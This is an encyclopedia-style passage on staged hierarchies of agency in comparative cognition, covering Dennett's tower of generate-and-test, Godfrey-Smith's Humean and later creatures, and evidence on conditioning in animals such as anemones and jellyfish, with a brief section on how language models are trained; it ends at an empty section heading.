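# Staged hierarchies of agency in evolutionary biology and comparative cognition

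## What is a staged hierarchy of agency?

A staged hierarchy of agency is an ordered list of kinds of agent in which each kind has a capacity that the kinds below it lack. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed several, mostly to describe how animal minds differ and how human minds could have evolved from simpler ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "tower of generate-and-test" ranks creatures by whether their trial and error happens over generations, within a lifetime, inside the head, or with the help of words and other tools that someone else made. The psychologist Michael Tomasello ranks agents by how they control their actions, from animals that pursue a goal and adjust when they miss it to humans who hold themselves to shared standards. Researchers on animal learning mostly distinguish two kinds of behaviour, habit and goal-directed action, and tell them apart by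 making a reward worthless and watching whether the animal still works for it.

Definitions of "agent" vary, but a loose one is enough here: an agent is a system that uses what it detects about its surroundings to bring about some outcome. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency broadly enough to include the larva of a sponge, which swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. They also include a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand carried by the current does not qualify, even if it happens to follow the same path as the larva.

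That leaves a great many agents, and some seem much more sophisticated than others. A bacterium swimming toward sugar responds to a chemical it detects, but its genes largely determine the response, and improving a bad response takes selection over many generations. A laboratory rat can learn within its own lifetime that pressing a lever brings food. A child who leaves the cartoons to feed the neighbour's cat, as promised, is doing something different again. The child may get no treat for it but is keeping to a standard, and the neighbour could fairly complain if the child broke it.

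### What a hierarchy can claim

Someone who ranks these three with the bacterium at the bottom, as is natural, may be claiming any of several things, and evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

One possible claim is that the capacities differ in kind, so that the rat doesn't just have more of what the bacterium has. Darwin denied this about people and the higher animals, calling the difference between their minds "one of degree and not of kind". Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, tries to keep Darwin's gradualism while still marking out plateaus. He describes his own four creatures as deliberately oversimplified, "just cartoons or caricatures" of real minds. Gradual change can have abrupt effects, as when a toddler who has been growing by fractions of an inch can one day reach the door handle.

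A second claim is that the capacities evolved in the order listed. A third is that any agent with a higher capacity also has the lower ones, which would make the stages nested.

Order and nesting can each occur without the other. The ancestors of whales walked on land before any of them had flukes, yet whales today have flukes and no legs to walk on. Two capacities might also have evolved together, so that having one guarantees having the other although neither came earlier. And many capacities, such as spinning webs and echolocation, differ in kind without anyone ranking them as stages.

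The claim about nesting also has a stronger and a weaker version. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, calls a sequence "tower-like" when one cognitive mechanism must evolve before another, or at least always does. The difference matters a good deal for machines, though it may not matter much to a zoologist, who will find the same animals either way. If every animal with some higher capacity has the lower one merely because evolution happened to build them in that order, engineers could build the higher capacity alone. They would need to build both only if the higher capacity depends on the lower one in principle.

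A single ranked list may also be the wrong format. Chai and Railton propose seven capacities, including representing the environment, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, planning, learning from feedback and acting without outside control. Each comes in degrees, and an agent has a profile across all seven instead of a rank. Their examples of agents with low profiles include a vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and a larva that dodges threats. Neither is obviously higher than the other, and it isn't clear that ranking them would matter. A defender of stages has to show that the capacities on the list depend on one another in a way that makes the ranking informative.

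Stages can also be defined as either exclusive or nested, a choice that is partly about labelling. The bottom stage of Dennett's tower is the Darwinian creature, whose behaviour improves only through natural selection. If the stages are exclusive, a rat that learns from experience is no longer a Darwinian creature, because each animal gets only the label of the highest stage it has reached. If they are nested, the rat keeps the labels of the lower stages too, and organisms that go no further than the first stage are called "merely Darwinian". Godfrey-Smith reads Dennett as mostly treating his categories as exclusive, but prefers nested ones himself.

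The choice between nested and exclusive labels affects what a hierarchy implies, though. Nested labels mean that any animal with a higher capacity also has the lower one, so a single animal with the higher capacity but not the lower one would prove the scheme wrong. With exclusive labels, an animal at the third stage may or may not have kept the capacities of the second, so the hierarchy can look tidy even if no one has checked whether its capacities are nested.

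### Ladders and trees

Biologists tend to be wary of staged hierarchies, with good historical reason. European thinkers long arranged the whole of nature in one line, the Great Chain of Being or *scala naturae*, which ran from base matter up toward God. *Trees and networks before and after Darwin* describes a version in Charles de Bouelles's *Physicorum elementorum* that had 25 levels, four of which were earth, water, air and fire. The idea outlasted its theological basis, and well into the twentieth century some psychologists still expected animals to rank from fish to primates by how hard a learning problem they could solve.

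Lineages split and then evolve separately, so living species don't form a line from ancestor to descendant. A fish alive today is not an ancestor of primates, and its lineage has been evolving for exactly as long as theirs. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, say every living species is at the top of its own evolutionary axis. They are wary even of treating simple forms of learning as the bottom rung of a ladder, because much of the variety in animal minds consists of networks built from those same simple processes. Theofanopoulou and Boeckx (2015), in *Cognitive phylogenies, the Darwinian logic of descent*, raise a related objection to diagrams that add each more sophisticated trait as a new node above the older shared ones. They argue that traits are distributed across species in a much messier way.

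Separate lineages can also evolve similar abilities. Western scrub jays hide food and later remember what they hid, where, and how long ago, so they don't look for worms that will have spoiled. Cuttlefish, which are molluscs and so rank below birds on the old scale, also appear to remember what they ate, where, and when. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, the two lineages split more than 550 million years ago. If both really have this kind of memory, it may well have evolved twice.

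None of this rules out stages. Suppose that capacity X appears early in a family tree, and capacity Y appears later and independently on several of the branches that already have X. The branches will differ, but none will have Y without X unless it has lost X. Godfrey-Smith would say that there is then something of a tower inside the tree. Each pair of capacities has to be checked against evidence from animals to see whether it fits this pattern.

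*Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to critics of the *scala naturae*, defends the idea of improvement over the course of evolution and recommends a modified scale made up of "integrative levels". A staged hierarchy doesn't need this stronger claim, because one capacity can tend to precede another without the later stages being better.

### Two kinds of conditioning

Most hierarchies put some form of learning near the bottom, and psychologists have long distinguished two basic forms. In one, classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another regardless of what the animal does. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov rang a bell and then fed a dog, whether or not it salivated. After enough repetitions, the dog salivated at the bell.

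In instrumental conditioning, an animal learns from the consequences of its own actions. Noba's *Conditioning and Learning*, a teaching text, gives the standard example of a hungry rat that accidentally presses a lever while exploring its cage and receives a food pellet. As this happens repeatedly, the rat presses the lever more often. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the general pattern in his law of effect, which states that behaviour becomes more likely when its results are satisfying and less likely when they are unpleasant.

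Pairing alone isn't enough for learning, even in Pavlov's simple experiment. If a dog already expects food when it hears a bell, and the experimenter then starts turning on a light with the bell, the dog learns little or nothing about the light. Psychologists call this blocking. The usual explanation is that learning requires surprise, a gap between what the animal expected and what it got, and food after the bell no longer surprises the dog.

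The neurobiologist Björn Brembs, whose view Godfrey-Smith discusses, thinks that researchers could describe most cases of learning as either form. Perhaps the rat simply learns that the experience of pressing a lever predicts food, much as the dog learns that a bell does. Godfrey-Smith answers that an animal limited to classical conditioning could come to expect food after a press, but would have no reason to press again and would have to wait for the lever to go down. In practice an experimenter may struggle to tell which process is at work in a particular animal, but his argument seems enough to show that sensitivity to which events follow which and sensitivity to reward are different capacities.

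### Morgan's canon

It is generally hard to tell which capacity an animal has used, because a sophisticated mechanism and a simple one can produce the same behaviour. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British founder of comparative psychology, had a dog that could let itself out by lifting the latch of a gate with its head. Morgan knew that the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and had learned the trick from there, but a visitor might have concluded that it understood latches.

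In 1894 Morgan turned this caution into a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. *Morgan's Canon* (Steward 2018) describes Morgan's own scale as running from instinct through intelligence to reason. People often forget that the canon has an exception. If independent evidence already shows that an animal has the higher capacity, the canon allows us to use that capacity to explain other things the animal does.

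Many scientists read the canon as a preference for simple explanations, but it is hard to say which explanation is simplest. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of causal learning in chimpanzees. Denying them the human kind is simpler if we count mental processes, but granting it may be simpler if we count evolutionary changes, because they are such close relatives of ours. Morgan himself warned that the simplicity of an explanation doesn't make it true. Steward would drop the canon altogether, because it allows a verdict even when the evidence fails to separate a high explanation from a low one. In such cases, Steward argues, scientists should suspend judgement and run a better experiment.

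That objection seems logically right, though the canon is still useful for curbing wishful thinking about one's own pets. But it can't be evidence for a hierarchy of capacities, because applying it requires ranking them first. It may even distort the evidence. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich has pointed out that if researchers explain every unclear case by simple associative learning, such learning will seem more widespread than the data show, and how widespread it is is one of the main reasons people give for preferring it as an explanation. Dennett openly describes the tower as a canon of parsimony itself, under which human-level comprehension must be demonstrated rather than assumed from the start.

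### How AI systems are trained

It is also hard to tell what lies behind an artificial system's performance. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network made of many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called weights, are set during training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides this training into two main stages.

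In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of text. After an error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Post-training then shapes the model for use. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or carries out a task, receives a score, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. This process resembles the training of the rat with its lever because research on animal learning inspired the early tools of reinforcement learning.

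After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Its context, the material it is working from at the time, changes from moment to moment. The context consists of the model's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents someone has supplied, and the reasoning steps the model has written out. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, also receives the results of its actions as context.

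If a user mentions that the local library closes early on Tuesdays, an AI model can plan around this for the rest of the conversation without any change to its weights. In a new conversation, the fact is gone unless the surrounding software saved a note and puts it back into the context. If the same fact had appeared often enough in the training text, it would be in the weights, and the model could use it in any conversation without being told. So when someone reports that an AI system has "learned" something, it helps to find out which kind of learning they mean.

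## How does Dennett's tower of generate-and-test work?

The tower began as a defence of the law of effect, Thorndike's principle that animals repeat what has satisfying results. Behaviourists had tried to explain all learning with it, and by the 1970s it was fairly clear that they couldn't. Dennett agreed that they had failed, but argued in a 1975 paper, "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", that any adequate psychology would still need some version of the law. The paper is now a chapter of his essay collection *Brainstorms* (1981).

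### Explaining intelligence without intelligence

An economist can explain why scarce goods cost more by assuming that people know what they want and aren't fools. Dennett argues that psychologists can't just assume this, because their job is to explain how such creatures come to exist. Bringing in an intelligent creator, or a clever little man at the controls of the brain, doesn't help, because someone would then have to explain the intelligence of the creator or the little man.

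Darwin's theory already meets this demand in explaining the design of bodies. Genes vary more or less at random, some organisms leave more offspring than others, and nothing in the process has to understand what a wing is for. The law of effect works similarly within a single life. An animal produces various responses, rewards make some more likely to recur, and the rest die out. Neither process presupposes intelligence, which is why Dennett thinks the behaviourists had good reason to cling to the law of effect, even though they applied it too narrowly.

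An explanation of intelligence can include little men if their jobs can be broken down until a machine could do them. A programmer who wants a computer to answer questions in English might start by dividing the job among imaginary little men, one to recognise questions and another to find the subject of each sentence. The programmer then divides each of their jobs among less intelligent little men, until the least intelligent only have to pick the larger of two numbers, which a simple machine can do. When Dennett was writing, programmers often split a problem-solver into a generator, which proposes solutions, and a tester, which accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. They called this generate-and-test. Dennett compares it to the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose.

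Generate-and-test is one way to explain intelligence without presupposing it. Dennett also argues, by elimination, that all genuine learning must involve it. Learning gives a system a new design, and the information that picks out this design must come from somewhere. If it all comes from outside, as when a programmer rewrites the code, then someone else has redesigned the system and it hasn't learned. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, as a tadpole's guarantees legs, then the design work happened earlier. In the remaining cases, the old design doesn't fully determine the new one, and the rest must come from undesigned contributions, supplied by chance or experience. These are no more likely to help than chance allows, so to do better, the system's old design must include a way to reject the bad ones, which makes the process generate-and-test.

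Dennett calls this argument intuitive and sketchy. It seems right, but it covers some cases only by stretching the meaning of "generate". Suppose a mother tells her child once that the stove is hot, and the child stays away from it. The child has learned something without producing any variants. The argument covers this case only if the mother's remark counts as the undesigned contribution and the child's tendency to trust her counts as the test. *Without Miracles*, a book about selection theories of knowledge, raises a similar worry that such a theory may be true merely by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried. The book also points out that a theory that can be stated in this empty way may have a falsifiable version too.

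The selection behind an idea may also have happened long ago. Picasso boasted that he didn't search but found. Dennett (2001), in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, doesn't believe him, partly because he had seen dozens of variations on a single theme at an exhibition of Picasso's drawings. At most, he thinks, Picasso searched so efficiently that it didn't feel like searching. But efficient searching depends on earlier learning or inherited talent, so a brilliant idea may owe more to trials long past than to the artist's current ones. If the argument works, it shows that selection happened at some point, but not that there are four kinds of creature or that they evolved in a particular order.

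### From the law of effect to the tower

The American psychologist Donald Campbell defended a very similar view at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974 for the study of knowledge from an evolutionary point of view. He held that all genuine increases in knowledge rest on "blind variation and selective retention". "Blind" means that variants arise without foreknowledge of which will succeed.

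Campbell's system also included a way to rule out actions before trying them. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, knowledge that a creature has retained can do some of the selecting that the environment would otherwise do. Campbell called such knowledge a "vicarious selector". For example, someone who has learned that thin ice cracks can avoid it without stepping on it first. Selectors can themselves vary and undergo selection, so they form a nested hierarchy. Dennett's 1975 paper contains much the same two ideas. He supposes that some creatures have an "inner environment" that encourages or discourages possible actions before the creature performs them. This inner environment can itself improve with experience, so the creature learns how to learn.

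In that paper, only the Skinnerian creatures have their name. All four names appear in Dennett's lecture *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), which also introduces the tower under its present title. Dennett then included the tower in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and, with revisions, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Godfrey-Smith, who thinks a stage is missing between the Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures, points out that Dennett uses the tower both to mark stages in the history of minds and as part of a general account of how design and meaning are possible in a purely physical world. Dennett expects that different lineages took the steps unevenly and with a good deal of overlap.

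### Four creatures and eight actions

Suppose a hungry creature can do any of eight things. One gets it food, one kills it, and the other six have no effect.

In Darwinian creatures, mutation and the reshuffling of genes generate variants, and survival and reproduction test them. Improvement takes generations, and an error can kill the organism. If each newborn's genes commit it at random to one of the eight actions, one in eight will die from its action, one in eight will eat, and the rest will repeat a useless action until they starve. Those that eat can pass on the right action. Without further mutation, all of their offspring will eat too, though none of them has learned anything.

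Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, generate variants by trying different actions during their own lives. The test is a signal, such as the taste of food or pain, that makes the creature more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. Natural selection shaped these signals, because a creature born attracted to injury and averse to food would soon die. The signals also let an animal learn from errors it survives. If it burns its nose, it can avoid the fire next time, whereas a purely Darwinian lineage improves only when some of its members fail to reproduce.

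Some errors are still fatal. Suppose that a Skinnerian creature tries the eight actions in random order, without repeating any, until it eats. The fatal action and the one that feeds it are equally likely to come first, so the creature dies half the time and eats the other half. Learners are still four times as likely to eat as the first Darwinian generation, in which the fatal action killed only one in eight but six in eight starved and one in eight ate.

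Whether it is better to inherit an action or learn one depends on how much the world changes. If the same action always brings food, the Darwinian lineage inherits it from the second generation on, while the learners' offspring have to start from scratch and half of every generation dies. If the actions swap their effects in every generation, an inherited action is useless, and the learners are on average four times as likely to eat. Dennett makes the related point that fixed routines in brains work very well where the environment is regular enough to predict, and more flexible control becomes worth having where it isn't.

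Popperian creatures generate possible actions and test them in an inner environment, which has to contain information about the outside world. A trial may take only a moment, and if the test works, the creature can drop a bad idea without acting on it. Dennett named these creatures for a remark by Karl Popper, a philosopher who held that science advances by proposing hypotheses that evidence could refute and dropping the ones it does refute. Popper said that such an arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". For example, someone who remembers that a strange mushroom poisoned a neighbour can reject the hypothesis that it is safe without risking death by eating it.

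Now suppose the creature's internal test spots the fatal action 90% of the time and never rejects a safe one. In the 10% of cases where the test fails, the creature relies on blind trial and error and dies half the time. Overall, it dies in 5% of cases and eats in the other 95%.

This benefit comes entirely from the test's accuracy. If a creature tossed a coin for each option and permanently discarded the losers, it would die from the fatal action 37.5% of the time, eat 37.5% of the time, and starve the remaining 25% of the time because it had discarded both the fatal action and the food. It would still be as likely to die from the fatal action as to eat, just as it is with no test. This is why Dennett insists that only real information about the outside world could make an internal test worth having.

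The inner environment doesn't need to be a replica of the world. Dennett jokes that if it were, the little stove in your head would burn the little finger you put on it. Pilots train in simulators that closely copy real flight, but they could also learn a lot about what not to do from a book. Some of the information in the inner environment may be innate. For example, babies who have just begun to crawl hang back from a sheet of glass over a drop, even if they have never fallen.

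Another kind of evidence comes from rats, which find food in a maze faster if they have already explored it when it had no food. Psychologists call this latent learning. It was a problem for the behaviourists, because nothing had rewarded the rats for learning the layout. Some behaviourists replied that exploring satisfies a "curiosity drive" and so is its own reward. Dennett thinks that curiosity is real and important but that this reply was empty, because it made any place with something to learn count as rewarding.

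Dennett applies the term "Popperian" generously, to mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates. He thinks that if any creatures are limited to blind trial and error, they are simple invertebrates. But his examples differ. The rat in the maze may be comparing routes, while the baby may just be frightened by what it sees, without having considered crawling across and decided against it. Both fit Dennett's definition because stored information can screen out a bad move in each case. If "Popperian" meant picturing the consequences of an action, the list of animals would probably be shorter.

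Gregorian creatures equip their inner environments with tools that others have made. They are named after the British psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed that a pair of scissors is both a product of intelligence and a source of it. A child who gets a pair can cut neatly without having to invent them. Gregory called the intelligence stored in the scissors "potential intelligence", and the clever actions they make possible "kinetic intelligence". He considered words especially important and called them "mind tools". Words can improve both the generator and the tester. Someone who knows the word "allergy" can suspect that peanuts caused a rash, and can ask a doctor whether that makes sense.

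One person can tell another in a sentence what took generations to learn. In the example, a reliable informant names the action that brings food, and the creature eats on its first try without risk. Someone else may have died finding out which action works. But a liar could kill the creature on its first try, whereas a blind choice would kill it only one time in eight.

Gregorian creatures have reason to check what others tell them, and they can use words to do so. Dennett treats science as the most deliberate form of generate-and-test, in which people make their mistakes in public so that others can help correct them. He says that chimpanzees may be good at reading one another but never discuss what they have noticed.

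### Competence without comprehension

Dennett sometimes describes these creatures as if they talked to themselves. The Skinnerian creature asks "What do I do next?", and the Popperian creature first asks "What should I think about next?" He adds that neither has to ask itself anything, and that each behaves as it would if it had asked. An animal that does the right thing without understanding why it is right has what Dennett calls "competence without comprehension".

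Dennett takes the idea from one of Darwin's early critics, a writer named MacKenzie, who complained that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer" of living things. Dennett thinks this is a fair description of the theory, and that the theory is true. He thinks it also describes minds, which consist of parts that don't understand what they are doing.

An animal can seem to understand more than it does, as Morgan's dog did at the gate. A child could copy a weaverbird's nest blade by blade, and a film of the two might suggest that they were thinking in much the same way. Changing the circumstances can reveal the difference. Dennett describes an experiment in which L. Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers, which plastered the loudspeakers with mud. The same response helps to mend a dam in a stream, but these beavers were evidently reacting to the sound rather than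 to any idea of what a dam is for.

That result doesn't show how much other animals understand, or even how much beavers understand about other things. According to Why Evolution Is True's *A philosophical catfight in the TLS* (2017), the philosopher David Papineau objects to Dennett's contrast between people, who can comprehend why they run from predators, and zebras, which supposedly can't. They disagree partly over what should count as comprehension. A zebra can't explain what lions do to zebras, but it might still connect the lion with danger in a way that affects more than its running. Dennett accepts that comprehension is partial and variable even in people, which makes it harder to say that zebras have none.

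### How one creature turns into the next

Dennett describes what each kind of creature can do but says less about how one kind could have evolved into the next. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, finds him reasonably clear about the origin of Skinnerian creatures. In his account, neurons compete to form lasting connections, rewards preserve the connections behind successful behaviour, and natural selection favours organisms that find the right things rewarding. She finds no comparable account of how Popperian creatures arose. In the 1975 paper, Dennett simply supposed that mutants with inner environments appeared and that those with useful ones did well. This explains why selection would keep an inner environment, but not how an animal could come to have one.

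Clatterbuck also asks what selects among the options during an internal trial. An animal can compare what it expects to see with what it then sees, but if it is only considering a jump across a ditch, it has no outcome to compare. Dennett can't put a judge in its head to decide which imagined jump looks best, because that judge would be another homunculus, whose intelligence would also need explaining.

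Dennett conceded in a reply the same year that he had skimped on the transitions, and he sketched a way to fill the gap. He calls the four creatures caricatures and says they are more like specifications for minds than accounts of how minds work. Between the Skinnerian and the Popperian, he suggests, there could be animals that rank their options by the feelings these arouse, as though some possible actions had a bad smell. His main example is the Garcia effect, in which a rat that has once been sick after eating a new food avoids that food from then on. The rat doesn't need to understand digestion or to learn slowly by eating the food again and again. But an experimenter can easily fool it into avoiding a harmless food by making it sick with a drug.

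This seems to be a good answer to the question about selection, at least in simple cases. Nausea can stop an animal from eating something without the need for an inner judge, and Dennett had already described bodily reactions as a filter in *Kinds of Minds*. The answer is less helpful in explaining where internal models come from. An animal may hate getting wet, but that won't stop it from trying a new jump unless it first connects the jump with landing in the water. Dennett's sketch includes a feeling that could reject the jump, but leaves largely unexplained how the animal makes that connection.

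Clatterbuck's remaining worries are about language. Dennett thinks that hearing "hammer" whenever someone uses a certain kind of object to join pieces of wood can make a listener notice a use for the object that they had missed. But on one prominent view, people differ from other animals in their grasp of abstract relations. If listeners need that grasp before words can show them anything really new, words can't be what gave it to them. Clatterbuck also asks why, if words are so powerful, dogs and bonobos that live around human speech get so much less out of it than we do.

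Dennett replies that people come to understand words by using them. Infants babble before they mean anything, and adults often get by with words they only half understand. Cooperation and shared attention didn't have to come first either, because they could have evolved together with language, starting from cruder kinds of imitation. To explain why only humans took this path, he guesses that something about our ancestors' social life favoured labels for things with many uses, and not just signals like alarm calls.

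Grabarczyk (2019), in *Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?*, argues that Dennett's account of how words brought comprehension relies on a notion of linguistic meaning that Dennett never explains. The objection is particularly awkward for Dennett because he set out to explain intelligence without assuming it. Dennett (2020), in *Comment on "Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?"*, admitted that his treatment of meaning had been "rather perfunctory".

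## Do learning abilities evolve in a fixed order?

Godfrey-Smith thinks learning abilities evolve in a fixed order, up to a point. In his revision of Dennett's tower, the lowest three kinds of creature form a sequence in which each builds on the one before. The abilities above them form a network, and animals may have them in various combinations. He also adds a stage that Dennett left out, for animals that learn by classical conditioning.

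### Humean creatures

Godfrey-Smith calls these animals Humean creatures, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume thought that ideas that occur together in the mind come to prompt each other, through an attraction a little like gravity. Reward isn't essential to this kind of association, or to how Pavlov's dog learned to salivate at the bell.

The dog's response stays much the same while its trigger changes, and the pattern of bells and meals determines the new trigger. This differs from trial and error, in which the dog would try a range of responses to the bell and keep the one that works. Biologists used to call such processes "instructive" as opposed to selective. Godfrey-Smith agrees with Dennett that natural selection had to build the capacity, but he thinks it built "not more selection but something else". If he is right, Dennett was wrong that all genuine learning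 involves generate-and-test, unless "generate" is defined as broadly as it had to be to cover the child who learned about the stove from a single warning.

Classical conditioning can work in a very simple neural circuit. Suppose neuron A detects food, neuron B detects a bell, and both connect to neuron C, which produces a response. At first, only A's connection is strong enough to make C fire. If the bell and the food keep coming together, B will keep firing when C does. Under Hebb's rule, connections between neurons that fire together get stronger, so eventually B can make C fire without any food. Rethink Priorities' *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 3* describes a study that found classical conditioning in a rat's spinal cord after the researchers had cut it off from the brain.

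Instrumental conditioning needs a more complex mechanism than this, because the animal has to register how its action turned out, and the result has to affect what it does next time. Godfrey-Smith still sees no reason in principle why an animal couldn't learn from rewards and be incapable of classical conditioning. He suspects that no such animal exists because classical conditioning is so easy to build and so useful. *Two evolutionary conserved fundamental learning mechanisms* (Brembs 2014) gives some support to the idea that the two kinds of learning can occur separately. It describes work on sea snails and fruit flies that isolates a "pure" form of operant conditioning, roughly another name for instrumental conditioning, and traces some of its physiology and biochemistry. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the nesting at the bottom of the tower is of the weaker sort, which reflects only what evolution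 happened to build.

### Which animals can learn what

Godfrey-Smith takes most of his evidence from a 2013 review of invertebrate learning by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Nearly all familiar animals are bilaterians, which have a left and a right side. The review lists classical conditioning in most of the bilaterian groups it covers, with a few exceptions that include millipedes, barnacles and sea squirts. Even the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn by classical conditioning.

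Instrumental conditioning is much patchier. Researchers had reported it in bees, crabs and crickets, but not in spiders or wasps, though both are capable of classical conditioning. Some molluscs could do it and others apparently couldn't. No one had reported it in any worm. If we take the review at face value, every Skinnerian creature is also Humean, but many Humean creatures aren't Skinnerian.

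The review lists abilities that researchers have demonstrated, so an animal may have abilities that are not on the list. An animal can fail a test because the experimenter chose the wrong stimulus, and negative results are harder to publish. Godfrey-Smith therefore treats a missing report as provisional evidence that the ability is missing, and gives that evidence more weight for animals that many people have studied, such as the nematode.

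But the nematode is also a borderline case. It avoids food that has made it sick, which looks like learning from consequences. It may instead be a Humean creature that has learned only that a certain taste predicts feeling unwell, and that already tended to withdraw when unwell.

The evidence about timing is indirect too. Instrumental conditioning is so scattered across the family tree that it probably evolved several times. Classical conditioning may have evolved only once, some 600 million years ago or earlier, but it is so easy to build that it may have evolved several times.

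Classical conditioning also comes in more and less sophisticated forms. Bernard Balleine and colleagues gave rats a sweet drink that tasted of both orange and lime, and then an unsweetened drink that tasted only of lime. These rats later preferred orange more strongly than rats whose lime drink had been sweet. They seem to have worked out, in retrospect, that the orange flavour went with the sugar. Three connected neurons couldn't make that inference. So even if the simplest classical conditioning came before instrumental conditioning, the version we see in rats may have come after it.

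### Anemones and jellyfish

When Godfrey-Smith was writing, the only report of classical conditioning outside the bilaterians accepted in the review was a 1975 study of a sea anemone. Anemones, jellyfish and corals are cnidarians, which have nerves but no central brain. Their lineage split from that of the bilaterians perhaps 650 or 700 million years ago. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, another staged account, dismisses the anemone report as unreplicated and places the origin of associative learning, which includes both kinds of conditioning, in the early bilaterians.

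The anemone result now looks much stronger. Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, paired a light with a small electric shock, which makes the starlet sea anemone pull in its tentacles. After 20 pairings in 50 minutes, 72% of the animals retracted when the light came on alone. Shocks might simply make anemones more likely to retract, so a second group got the same lights and shocks at different times, and 30% of them retracted. So did 11% of animals that had received only lights and 8% of those that had received only shocks. Each group had 36 animals. When the researchers tracked larger groups by computer and counted only clear contractions, the gap between paired and unpaired training was smaller, at 49% against 24%.

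The jellyfish result is harder to interpret. Jan Bielecki and colleagues studied Caribbean box jellyfish, which have to avoid mangrove roots in murky water. Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain* explains that the team put them in tanks with striped or plain grey walls. Jellyfish in a tank with black and white stripes never hit the wall, and those in a plain grey tank kept hitting it. With grey and white stripes, which look like distant roots, they hit the wall at first but learned to avoid it within seven and a half minutes, after three to five bumps. Oceanbites' *Thinking out of the box* reports that by the end these jellyfish kept about 50% further from the wall and made four times as many turns to avoid it.

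Ken Cheng, who co-wrote the 2013 review, presents this in his commentary *Associative learning* (2023) as the first convincing case of operant conditioning in a cnidarian. That would make box jellyfish Skinnerian creatures. But they already had a manoeuvre for turning away from obstacles. Perhaps they only learned that faint stripes predict a bump, and so began the manoeuvre earlier, much as the dog began salivating earlier.

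A second experiment by the same team seems to fit this reading. They isolated the jellyfish's eye structures, which contain most of the relevant neurons, and exposed them to paired stimuli. According to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*, the structures learned within five sessions, but not when the stimuli were unpaired. An isolated eye can't steer away from anything, so its responses didn't affect which stimuli it received. That sounds like classical conditioning. Outside scientists also wanted more tests. The neuroscientist Catharine Rankin asked whether the jellyfish would stop avoiding the stripes if the stripes no longer led to bumps.

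Neither study contradicts the nesting, because no one has shown that box jellyfish are incapable of classical conditioning. But the studies do make it less certain how learning evolved. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* reports that researchers disagree about whether the ancestors of cnidarians could already learn or whether learning evolved several times. If the common ancestor of jellyfish and bees had both kinds of conditioning, their distribution today would tell us very little about which came first. Spiders and wasps would either have lost the abilities they seem to lack, or have them even though no one has managed to elicit them.

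### Four ways up from trial and error

Godfrey-Smith describes four abilities that could come after the Skinnerian stage, and he doesn't put them in any order. Others have often hoped that a single kind of learning would explain all higher abilities. Dennett (2018) attributes this hope to Darwin, who thought an expanded form of association could lead from "the lowest fishes" to humans, and to Skinner, who had the same ambitions for operant conditioning.

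One is abstraction. Experimenters can train honeybees to choose the larger of two objects, then show them a new pair of different sizes. The bees still choose the larger one, even if the other more closely resembles the object that used to bring a reward. Godfrey-Smith calls such animals Carnapian creatures, after the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He admits that the category is vague, and animals can have more or less of the ability.

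Pearlian creatures, which he names after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, understand causes well enough to intervene. Suppose the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. A Humean creature may come to expect fruit when it feels the wind. A Skinnerian creature that happens to shake a branch and get fruit may do it again. A Pearlian creature can see what the wind did and realise that it could shake the branch itself.

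Tolmanian creatures make maps. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that animals have "cognitive maps", partly because they can take shortcuts that no reward has taught them. Showing that an animal uses a map takes some care, since it can also get home by following a scent, heading for a landmark or keeping track of its own movements. Honeybees have found their way home after experimenters disrupted several of these simpler methods.

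Mimetic creatures copy others. Researchers have reported imitation in red-footed tortoises, stingrays and, more controversially, octopuses, none of which is very social. These lineages are so distantly related that imitation almost certainly evolved more than once.

Godfrey-Smith illustrates how animals could have some of these abilities without others. He suggests that bees may be able to copy, map and abstract without a rich idea of cause, that octopuses may copy and map but have little use for abstraction, and that stingrays and tortoises may only copy. But these examples would also fit a ladder, with copying at the bottom, then mapping, then abstraction. To rule out every ladder, we would need two animals that each have an ability the other lacks. That requires good evidence that an ability is absent, which is the hardest kind to get. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges this difficulty and allows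 that researchers may yet find that a single innovation underlies several of his branches.

### Crows, toddlers and a puzzle box

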